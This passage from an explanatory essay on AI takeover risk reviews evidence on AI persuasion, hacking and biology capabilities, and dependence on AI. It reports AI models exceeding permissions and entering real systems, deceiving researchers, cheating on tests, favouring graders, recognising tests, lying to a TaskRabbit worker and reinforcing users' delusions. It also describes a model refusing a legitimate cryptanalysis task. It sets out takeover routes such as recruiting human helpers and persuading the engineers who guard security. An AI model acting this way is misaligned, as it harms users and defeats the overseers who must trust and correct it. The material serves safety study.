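The participants had also agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this makes persuasion much easier than it is in ordinary life, where people can ignore a message or slam the door. In the American midterm elections of 2026, one campaign that used chatbots to send text messages got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements but did worse than the polls predicted. That is weak evidence about persuasion, because many other things affect elections and viewers can't have a conversation with an advertisement.

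The expense of getting people's attention also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate that, with this expense included, AI can persuade a voter for $48–75, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is too small to transform politics.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. He thinks AI's overall ability to influence people is somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. But he also describes a study in which researchers from Zurich used AI to argue with people on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The AI changed people's minds more often than 98% of human users did. It also lied about itself, for example by claiming to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The people it argued with weren't paid and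 didn't know they were in a study, but they had come to a forum where people invite others to change their minds.

The Reddit study also points to a gap in the rest of the evidence. Most experiments test arguments, some of which contain false claims. They don't test blackmail, threats, impersonating a relative or exploiting a mental illness, because doing these things to participants would be unethical. A misaligned AI might do them anyway, so the experiments may underestimate how well it could manipulate people.

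### Why an AI might need only a few people

An AI planning a takeover might not need to persuade a large share of the public, as an election campaign does. Of the voters who replied to the chatbots in Tadepalli's example, 10–20% stayed in contact for an hour or more. If the AI wrote to a million people and they responded at the same rates, 17,000 would reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 would have long conversations. That might be more than enough to recruit people to rent warehouses or collect parcels, especially if they didn't know whom they were working for.

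Approaching so many people would also be risky. Suppose one person in 10,000 would help an AI seize power, and one in 1,000 would report it to the police. An AI that wrote to a million people would get 100 helpers and 1,000 police reports. It could reduce this risk by asking for something innocent first and revealing more only to people who seemed receptive.

Choosing the most receptive people doesn't help if the AI needs a particular person. If only four engineers can approve a change to a data centre's security, the AI has to persuade one of them. Requiring two people to approve the change makes this much harder. If the AI has a 10% chance with each of two engineers and they decide independently, its chance of persuading both is 1%. In practice the two would probably talk to each other. That could help the AI if it persuaded one and that person convinced the other, or stop it if one raised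 the alarm.

Nearly all the persuaders in these experiments were strangers who had less than 15 minutes, but an AI could also spend months gaining someone's trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, and some people already treat AI as a companion. According to *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), studies that followed people over time found that some wanted more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

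Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the total change remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the change right after each conversation would approach a limit:

10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

If the person talked to the AI every week and the change from each conversation faded at the same steady rate, the total change would level off at about 50 points. Later conversations would probably have less effect than the first, because the person would already have heard the best arguments. But the person might come to trust the AI more, and the AI could learn which arguments worked on them.

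### A more informative experiment

A better test would resemble the AI box but use many people, real incentives and published results. Researchers could hire 900 people to guard confidential files for a fictional company for two months. Each guard would receive a £500 bonus at the end unless they released a file without permission. The researchers would warn all the guards that somebody might try to talk them into releasing one. An AI would then try to persuade one third of the guards, skilled humans would try to persuade another third, and nobody would try to persuade the rest.

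The researchers could let some guards act alone and require others to get a colleague's agreement. They could also compare a single conversation with weeks of friendly contact, and speech with text. They should record how many guards reported the attempt as well as how many gave in, since an AI that was caught nine times for every success would struggle to take over.

If a large share of the guards released files after talking to the AI, and few did so otherwise, that would be strong evidence that AI can persuade people to break rules even when they lose something real by doing so. A failure would be harder to interpret. Even if none of the 300 guards assigned to the AI gave in, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. A rate that low would be reassuring for a company that relied on a few well-chosen guards, but much less so for a society in which an AI could approach millions of people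 and needed only a few hundred to agree.

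## Tests of hacking, biology and disobedience in current models

An AI that could persuade people would still need other skills to take over by force. Gaining control of physical systems would probably involve hacking, and RAND's disease scenario requires skill in biology. Developers and governments now test new models for both skills. They also test whether models lie, cheat or exceed their permissions without being asked to.

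A model that breaks a code has proved that it has the skill to do so. A clean record in tests is much weaker evidence about its goals, because a model can fake good behaviour.

### Breaking codes

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method of proving that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for an American government standard for signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster way to attack it. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

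The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to find a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration, and argues that the review process worked as intended.

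One researcher worked with the model but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mainly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable before another found a way to use it.

Anthropic also used the model to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found an attack 200–800 times faster than the best known one, though still far too slow to use. At first it refused to try, on the grounds that improvement was impossible, and a researcher had to keep pushing it to look for something new. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking an attack that the model had found in a week, and people overseeing a superintelligence could fall much further behind.

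Other models can break codes too. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers gave five models 191 code-breaking tasks. Each model broke 65–86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 of the full-strength ones.

These results support the chess argument for tasks that an AI can practise easily, where it was already most convincing. Breaking into a power company is harder to practise, because its staff may notice a failed attempt and change their defences.

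### Hacking and who can use it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat the more specialised Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test it covers. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive capabilities. This is compatible with the HAWK result, because finding a mathematical flaw in a published design is different from inventing a new way to attack defended computers.

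Anthropic nevertheless limits who can use these skills. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models released in November are the same underlying system. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Such limits may not keep the skills rare for long. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as companies' closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If a dangerous skill spreads this quickly, defenders have only a few months to prepare after it first appears, and more developers can make a mistake with it.

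### Biology in a real laboratory

Models do well on written biology tests, but these tests don't show whether a model can help someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 randomly chosen participants could use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

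Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five in the internet group. The researchers and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters had expected AI to make a large difference.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
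| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual completion rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |

So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

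There were also signs that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate is very uncertain too.

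The models were least useful for exact details, which they often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that written instructions can't. Lee expects this kind of tacit knowledge to slow automation.

An AI without a body would need people to do its laboratory work, so the trial is relevant to takeover as well as to terrorism. It suggests that an AI in mid-2025 couldn't have turned ordinary recruits into competent laboratory workers within two months. But an AI that was good at persuading people could try to recruit trained scientists instead. The researchers made the work easier in some ways by providing a full laboratory and dividing the project into separate tasks.

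### How developers rate newer models

The models in that trial are now well over a year old. Anthropic rates newer models on whether they have capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons (a threshold it calls CB-1) or new ones (CB-2). It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human experts.

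Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 after asking experts to use it on difficult projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one project 13 of the 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they couldn't have finished within the allotted 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

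Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. He also thinks Anthropic should explain what result would have crossed the threshold.

Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work with old models, and Anthropic tested a new model mainly on planning and analysis, so neither study shows how much today's best AI would help in a laboratory. The goals in both tests were also far easier to achieve than human extinction.

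### Learning to please the grader

A dangerous skill matters much less if the AI is not inclined to misuse it. Training might give a model the unintended goal of pleasing its grader, the person or program that scores its answers. This goal usually produces the same behaviour as the goal of helping users, so it is hard to tell which one the model has learned.

If researchers convince a model that its grader prefers a certain style of computer code, the model might adopt that style to get a better score, or because it assumes that users like it too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for signs of scheming, separates these two motives. The researchers trained models on invented documents which stated that the grader preferred one thing and that users or developers preferred another, then observed which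 preference each model followed.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence that training can strengthen a goal nobody chose, and it supports the first step of Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems learn to make their results look better than they are. It doesn't show that a model would seize power to protect its score. The run also included no safety training, so a released model might behave differently.

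### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to handle longer tasks with less human help, but cancelled the release in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) summarises the reported reasons in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*: the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

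Pessimists can point out that OpenAI, one of the world's leading developers, built a model that tried to deceive it. Optimists can answer that OpenAI noticed and gave up a valuable release. Carlsmith expected people to respond to early failures this way. But OpenAI could respond only because it noticed the deception, and a more capable model might hide it better.

### Exceeding permissions

Anthropic tests whether its models stay within their limits by running them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to separate a program from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often three models used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

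| Model | Release in 2026 | Share of scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. A model with a low overall level can still have a high rate of one particular kind of misbehaviour.

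Some breaches have affected people outside the test. In one hacking exercise, AISI had Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 attempts (21%). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing only after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

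Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious.

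### Small breaches and plans to gain power

An AI that exceeds its permissions to finish a task hasn't necessarily begun a takeover. An AI planning one would have reason to keep its access after finishing, gather resources the task didn't require and hide them for later use.

The smaller breaches that developers have studied in detail don't fit this pattern. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found that it overreached in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, and did so to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. The company found no long-term strategic deception and no sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had similarly found in December 2025 that models could sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of them sandbagging or trying to copy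 themselves spontaneously.

A model can be dangerous without seeking power for its own sake. AISI describes a model that kept trying to cheat on a hacking test that an error had made impossible to solve. It eventually tried to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The model was only trying to pass the test, but it treated access to other people's computers as a means to that end, which is the kind of reasoning instrumental convergence predicts. A far more capable AI with a bigger task might have reason to seek much more access.

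### When a model suspects a test

A model that would misbehave only when it could get away with it would have good reason to behave well in a test, and models increasingly notice when they might be in one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases in one alignment test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. OpenAI has noticed the same trend, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

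A clean test record is weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy if the model can recognise most tests. Suppose a company thinks its new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or pretending, and that a pretender behaves well in the tests it recognises and misbehaves in the rest. If a pretender recognises half of all tests, its chance of passing ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so a clean record makes the company almost certain that the model is trustworthy. If it recognises 96% of tests, its chance is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, and a clean record still leaves a 40% chance that the model is pretending.

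Real models may not be so calculating. A model that wonders whether it is being tested may behave just as it otherwise would. Suspicion could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions will have no real consequences, and bad behaviour in tests would then be hard to interpret too.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying behaviour outside tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, although a patient AI might behave well there too. Another approach is the one used in the grader study, where the researchers instilled the beliefs beforehand, so the test itself didn't have to reveal what they were looking for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. But one limitation it lists for this argument is that the models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

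### Early warning or artefact?

These results can be read as an early warning because several match what the theory predicted. Training made o3 favour its grader, GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly tried to deceive the people checking it, and Mythos 5 crossed boundaries that stood in the way of its goal. The models did this without anyone giving them a desire for power. If weak systems already do such things to complete minor tasks, systems that could overpower humanity may do much worse.

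One objection to this evidence is that the tests often invite the behaviour they find. Researchers weaken a sandbox, switch off safeguards, ask the model to break in or set a task that nobody can complete honestly. A model that believes it is in a simulation may see the test as a game, and playing a burglar in a video game doesn't make someone a thief. The models also pursued no goal beyond the task they were given, and the rate at which they left the sandbox fell by more than 90% within months.

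The video game comparison helps explain why the models misbehaved, but it isn't very reassuring. Claude's belief that it was in a simulation didn't protect the owners of the real systems it entered. An AI that controlled a power station could do great harm by making the same mistake, even if it had no hostile goal.

The falling rate may mean that Anthropic has taught its models to respect limits, in which case developers can correct this kind of fault fairly quickly. But the 3.1% rate could also come from a model that has learned to stay inside its sandbox when it suspects a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

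## Influence, money and dependence in AI systems already in use

A model may behave differently if it picks up signs that it is being tested, so researchers also study what happens when people use AI in ordinary life. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in 2024 and 700 million a year later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 1.2 billion people were using its products every week. CTV News reports that OpenAI's models also reach more than two million businesses.

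Most chatbot use is practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, though even that small share amounts to a large number of messages.

### Companions, loneliness and trust

In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used an AI companion, nearly four-fifths of companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship.

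People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had made them lonelier, or whether something else explained both.

Zhao and colleagues tested one of these explanations by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and met more people, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they had started using AI again. Most had used AI mainly to get things done, and without it, some asked other people for help instead. An assistant may therefore isolate people a little even if nobody designed it to be a companion.

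Few people seem to depend on AI companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social conversations with AI. It surveyed 1,000 of these users in May, and 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot if they no longer could, while 36% said they wouldn't miss it at all (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*). Only 11% said they would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family.

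People's trust in AI may matter more to a takeover than their affection for it. In a CIP survey of attitudes to AI among about 1,058 people in 70 countries, 38% trusted AI to make better decisions for them than government representatives would. This may reflect a low opinion of governments as much as a high opinion of AI. Either way, an AI could more easily take over decisions that people already wanted it to make.

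### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

Some chatbots have encouraged users to believe that they have a special spiritual identity or that others are persecuting them. *DelusionEval* (2026) summarises clinical research suggesting that a feedback loop may be responsible. For example, a user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a more extreme version of the suspicion and more confidence in it.

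The detailed evidence comes from people who came forward or whom others reported. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, and its researchers judged that delusions were present in 102. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people, most of whom had volunteered because they felt a chatbot had harmed them. Its researchers left out conversations that showed no sign of delusion. Studies like these can show how a delusion develops but not how often delusions occur.

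In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some, Claude answered a user's claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few people sent romantic or personal messages written by Claude, then regretted it because the words weren't really theirs.

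The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was around 490,000 people when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Another 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment. Many of those with signs of psychosis or mania may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. The report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, though they may worsen delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

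Users gave above-average ratings to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered moderately or severely risky. Developers often use ratings like these in training, so they could unintentionally train a model to flatter people or take over their decisions. This resembles the first stage of Christiano's scenario, in which AI learns to please the people who rate it. None of these studies found a chatbot encouraging a delusion in order to gain power, but an AI that sought power could begin by influencing the people who already ask it what to do.

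### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In early 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users liked GPT-4o's warmth and protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after two weeks' notice, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested, partly because the replacement seemed cold to them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

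In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 28% complained that nothing else could replace it.

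The campaign was small compared with ChatGPT's audience. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts each, and those Lai studied came from only 381 accounts. These users probably felt much more strongly than most ChatGPT users.

Users who liked GPT-4o campaigned to keep it, though nothing in these studies suggests that the model tried to prevent its own removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that this kind of attachment is a safety concern, since it can lead users to oppose a model's removal. If a company discovered that a popular model was misaligned, it might face a similar campaign from people who didn't believe the company or didn't care about the misalignment.

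OpenAI also says that the protests led it to improve the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users who fail to save a model can therefore still pass on the qualities they like in it to later ones. Over several generations, companies might select for AI that people want to defend, without any model aiming for this.

### People who use AI to manipulate others

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes real-world use of AI to influence people as "documented but not yet widespread". AI companies have investigated covert political campaigns that used their models and found little evidence that the public shared the material. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or companies flag as misleading is also classified as AI-generated. The true share could be higher, because people often can't recognise text written by AI.

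AI sometimes gives its users an advantage. One study in the report estimated that complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. Companies have also started to put advertisements in chatbot conversations, which gives them a reason to build AI that influences what people buy. A person or company chose the aim in all these cases. The cases support the view that persuasive AI is useful to whoever controls it, but they provide little evidence of what a misaligned AI would do with the same skill.

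### Agents that can spend money

Unlike chatbots, which can only advise, AI agents can act for their users. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts that their users connect. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to people who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta has a rival agent called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, CNA reports in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

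The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three things that affect how much harm an AI could do in a given setting: the importance of the systems it works with, the ways it can reach the outside world, and the actions it has permission to take. A shopping agent usually doesn't work with critical systems, but it has much more access and permission than an ordinary chatbot. The report also warns that agents could manipulate people in new ways, such as buying them presents or blackmailing them.

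Small permissions can add up when millions of people use the same system. If 10 million agents each wasted $20, the total would be $200 million. Many users might not notice or bother to complain, just as people in Thompson's model tolerate thefts that are not worth punishing. The company running the agents could stop them all at once, but only if it realised something was wrong.

In a limited sense, AI systems have already hired help and received money. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. Researchers had given the model its goal and helped it use the website. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. Neither system became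 financially independent of people.

### Who owns what an agent earns

An AI can't legally own property, so an agent's earnings normally belong to the person or company it works for. If an agent designs a logo and sells it through its user's account, the buyer pays the user, although a contract might give a share to the company that provides the agent. Money that an agent steals still belongs to the victim.

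An AI could control money without legally owning it. Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and an AI could hold such a key. An AI could also make every decision for a company that people legally owned. The owners would have the legal right to overrule it, but that right would do little to limit the AI if they approved whatever it suggested.

Identity checks make it harder for an AI to act without a human partner. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, models couldn't reliably pass the checks needed to rent computers from cloud companies. But an AI could get round the checks by persuading or paying someone to open an account.

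### Fraud that uses AI

Fraud is the clearest case so far of AI being used to take people's property. Criminals use AI to imitate the voices of relatives and managers, and some executives have transferred millions of dollars to impostors. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people mistook a copied voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

Nobody knows how much money people lose this way. The report found little systematic data on how common or serious such crimes are, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to report them. The number of incidents in public databases has risen sharply since 2021, but those databases rely on what people report, so better awareness could explain some of the increase.

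The criminals in these cases are human and keep the money. The frauds show that expropriation by deception works with today's tools, but not whether an AI would attempt it for itself. They also weaken the objection that takeover stories such as Yudkowsky and Soares's depend on unknown technology. In that story, the AI Sable begins by stealing money online, and at least that step could be done with existing technology.

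### Cyberattacks and military decisions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models to do 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for important decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and governments use AI in cyberattacks, but it couldn't establish whether AI had made attacks more common or more damaging overall.

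In February the report said that no general-purpose AI was known to have carried out a complete real-world attack by itself. Within months, agents that OpenAI was testing carried out such an attack, breaking into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge.

The report also describes experimental malware that, while running, contacts an AI model to get new code that helps it avoid detection. The model is too large to fit inside the malware, so defenders can disable the malware by getting the AI company to suspend the attacker's account. A misaligned AI trying to spread would have the same weakness until it found computers whose owners couldn't or wouldn't switch it off.

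Military use could give an AI system access to weapons without any hacking. The American government and Anthropic have been in dispute since Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reports that no written statement from the talks contained this promise.

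Even if governments keep such a promise, it may protect less than it seems to. People who work with automated systems tend to overlook problems the system doesn't flag and to follow its advice even when it is wrong, a habit called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have seen this in aviation as well as with newer AI. An officer with a minute to approve a target chosen by an AI is technically making the decision, but may have no independent way to check the target.

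### How dependence makes AI harder to switch off

Organisations usually start to depend on AI because it saves time, so staff use it more and managers arrange the work around it. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% about six months later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Skills can then disappear because staff get out of practice, like the doctors who became worse at finding tumours unaided, or because companies train fewer replacements. A British study in the report found that companies whose work AI could affect most had slowed their hiring, especially for junior jobs. A company that hires no junior engineers for ten years will eventually have few senior ones who could do the work without AI.

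As the cost of switching AI off rises, people need stronger evidence of danger to justify it. Suppose a company thinks a system has probability p of causing harm worth H, and switching it off would cost C. On these figures alone, the company should switch it off if:

p × H > C

If H is £100 million and C is £1 million, a probability above 1% is enough to justify switching the system off. If the company becomes so dependent on the system that C rises to £50 million, the probability must be above 50%. A warning that would once have led the company to switch the system off is then no longer sufficient, even though the system is no safer.

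The harm from switching off AI also depends on how many organisations do it at once. One hospital that stopped using AI could borrow staff from another or change to a different company's model. If every hospital had to stop on the same day because all the leading models shared a flaw, none could borrow staff from another. Patients might die, and a government would have to weigh that risk against a danger it couldn't prove.

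An AI could take advantage of this dependence without having planned it. It might stay useful until people depended on it too much to act on their doubts. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require an AI with such a plan.

So far, people have usually coped when they lost access to AI. Zhao and colleagues' participants gave it up for two weeks and became a little less lonely. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without serious disruption, though a newer model was ready to replace it. Neither case resembles losing an AI that runs a power grid. Organisations can also limit the harm from losing AI by making staff practise without it or by keeping a simpler system in reserve, if they are willing to pay for precautions they may never need.

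### What observation can miss

AI systems in ordinary use may have made no attempt to seize power because they don't want it, aren't capable of seizing it or haven't had a good opportunity. It is hard to tell which explanation is right by observing them. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems didn't have the capabilities to cause a loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. Agents have since become much better at these tasks.

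Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model tried to recruit a user for its own purposes once in every 10 million conversations, a sample the size of Sharma and colleagues' (1.5 million conversations) would have about a 14% chance of including at least one attempt. If 1.2 billion people each had one conversation a week, the same rate would produce about 120 attempts a week.

The incidents that become public are a biased sample. Journalists are drawn to dramatic stories about chatbots and delusions, but someone who slowly stops making their own decisions may never think of it as an incident. Criminals can run open models on their own computers, where no company can see what they are doing. Companies hold most of the records of how people use their AI, and outside researchers have limited access to them.

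## Expert surveys and forecasts

Researchers have also asked experts what they expect, because observing today's AI can't show what a superintelligence would do. Most surveys cover only the overall probability of disaster. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett instead asked how a disaster would happen, so their survey comes closest to comparing the ways it could happen. It predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

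### How experts divided up a catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% probability between five scenarios and "other". In the first scenario, a single superintelligence takes over, as in Bostrom's book. Two more came from an essay by Christiano. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure and people gradually lose influence. In the other, AI systems that seek influence eventually take control. The last two scenarios were war and deliberate misuse.

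The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". But individual researchers disagreed strongly. About 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. They also reported little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The median researcher gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. About 69% of the researchers had become less inclined to expect the first scenario since entering the field, perhaps because they now thought something else would go wrong first.

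These scenarios don't correspond to killing, manipulation and expropriation, since an AI could use all three in any takeover. The definition of a catastrophe due to AI was also broad enough to include a nuclear war that happened because there was no well-aligned AI to prevent it.

Later surveys show little more about the routes to disempowerment. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern various dangers deserved over the next 30 years. About 79% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). People could do both without a misaligned AI. The answers also don't show whether researchers thought a danger was likely or just very bad.

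### The AI Impacts survey

Those 1,345 people were part of a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts randomly assigned each of them one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

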